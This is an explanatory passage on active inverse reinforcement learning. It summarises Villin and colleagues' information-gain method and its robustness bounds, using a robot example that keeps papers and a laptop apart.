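In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose between such arrangements, which differ in their transition probabilities but not in the person's reward. For each arrangement, the learner takes every possible change in the reward weights and divides the change's effect on behaviour there by its total effect across the demonstrations so far. The largest ratio is the arrangement's information gain, and the learner requests a demonstration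 in the arrangement with the highest gain.

Suppose the robot has seen ten trips with the papers beside the laptop and one with a route across the laptop alone. Another trip in the usual arrangement has a gain of 1/10, because it can only refine the estimate of the sum of the penalties. Another trip in the new arrangement has a gain of 1, because only one trip so far would be scored differently if one penalty rose and the other fell by the same amount. The robot therefore chooses the new arrangement. If 99 of 100 available arrangements kept the papers beside the laptop, cycling through them all would use the informative one only once in 100 trips, while choosing by gain would soon use it for half the trips.

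The information gain depends on the unknown reward, so the full method begins with a warm-up in which the learner takes each arrangement in turn. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the largest loss across the available arrangements falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the arrangements can reveal, not on the number of arrangements. An arrangement outside the available set may have a further loss that more demonstrations cannot remove. If none of the available tables separates the papers from the laptop, the robot will still not have learned their individual penalties when it meets a table that does.

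In simulations with 100 mazes, choosing by information gain from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares within reach were equally good. The warm-up, which the proof requires, made the results worse. The choice of arrangement made no difference when they all revealed the same information. In every experiment, the expert followed maximum causal entropy exactly, and the learner knew how noisy the expert was.

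### Errors that recur in every answer

Villin and colleagues also consider an expert who acts on a slightly wrong reward, for instance because they have misunderstood the task. The learner then recovers the reward the expert acted on. Its loss under the true reward has two parts, one that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and another that remains however many there are, but is at most proportional to the expert's own loss.

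The same result applies when β is wrong. The limit on the bias grows with the square of the relative error, so an error of 50 per cent allows 25 times as much bias as an error of 10 per cent. The bias arises because the robot in the analysis also acts noisily, and rescaling the reward changes how noisy it is. A robot that always took the best action would not be affected, which is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that a wrong β does not change the ranking of policies.

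The guarantee requires the expert's mistake to be equivalent to the same small change in the reward in every arrangement. This condition may not hold for a driver who overlooks ice on only some roads, or for someone with false beliefs about how the robot arm moves. Their mistakes could cause larger errors than the bound allows.

What another demonstration can add depends on why the existing ones are inadequate:

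| Problem | What another demonstration adds |
|---|---|
| The person wasn't attending to the laptop | The distance they keep when they concentrate on it |
| The papers always lie beside the laptop | The separate penalties, if the robot asks for a table that separates them |
| The person doesn't know about a second exit | Very little, unless the request mentions the exit |
| The camera makes the gap to the laptop look larger than it is | The same wrong distance again |

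In the last case, a targeted question can make matters worse. The person misled by the camera angle wanted a distance of 20 centimetres but demonstrated 12, with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot asks them to concentrate on the distance, they may reduce the standard deviation to 0.5 centimetres while still demonstrating 12. With β = 1, the inferred weight then rises from 0.5 to 2, so the robot keeps to the wrong distance more strictly.

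A new demonstration can expose this error only if it removes the cause. For example, the robot could ask the person to stand beside the table and guide the arm by hand, without the camera. If the average distance changes from 12 to 20 centimetres, at least one of the two sets of demonstrations must be misleading, but the robot still has to determine which set to use.
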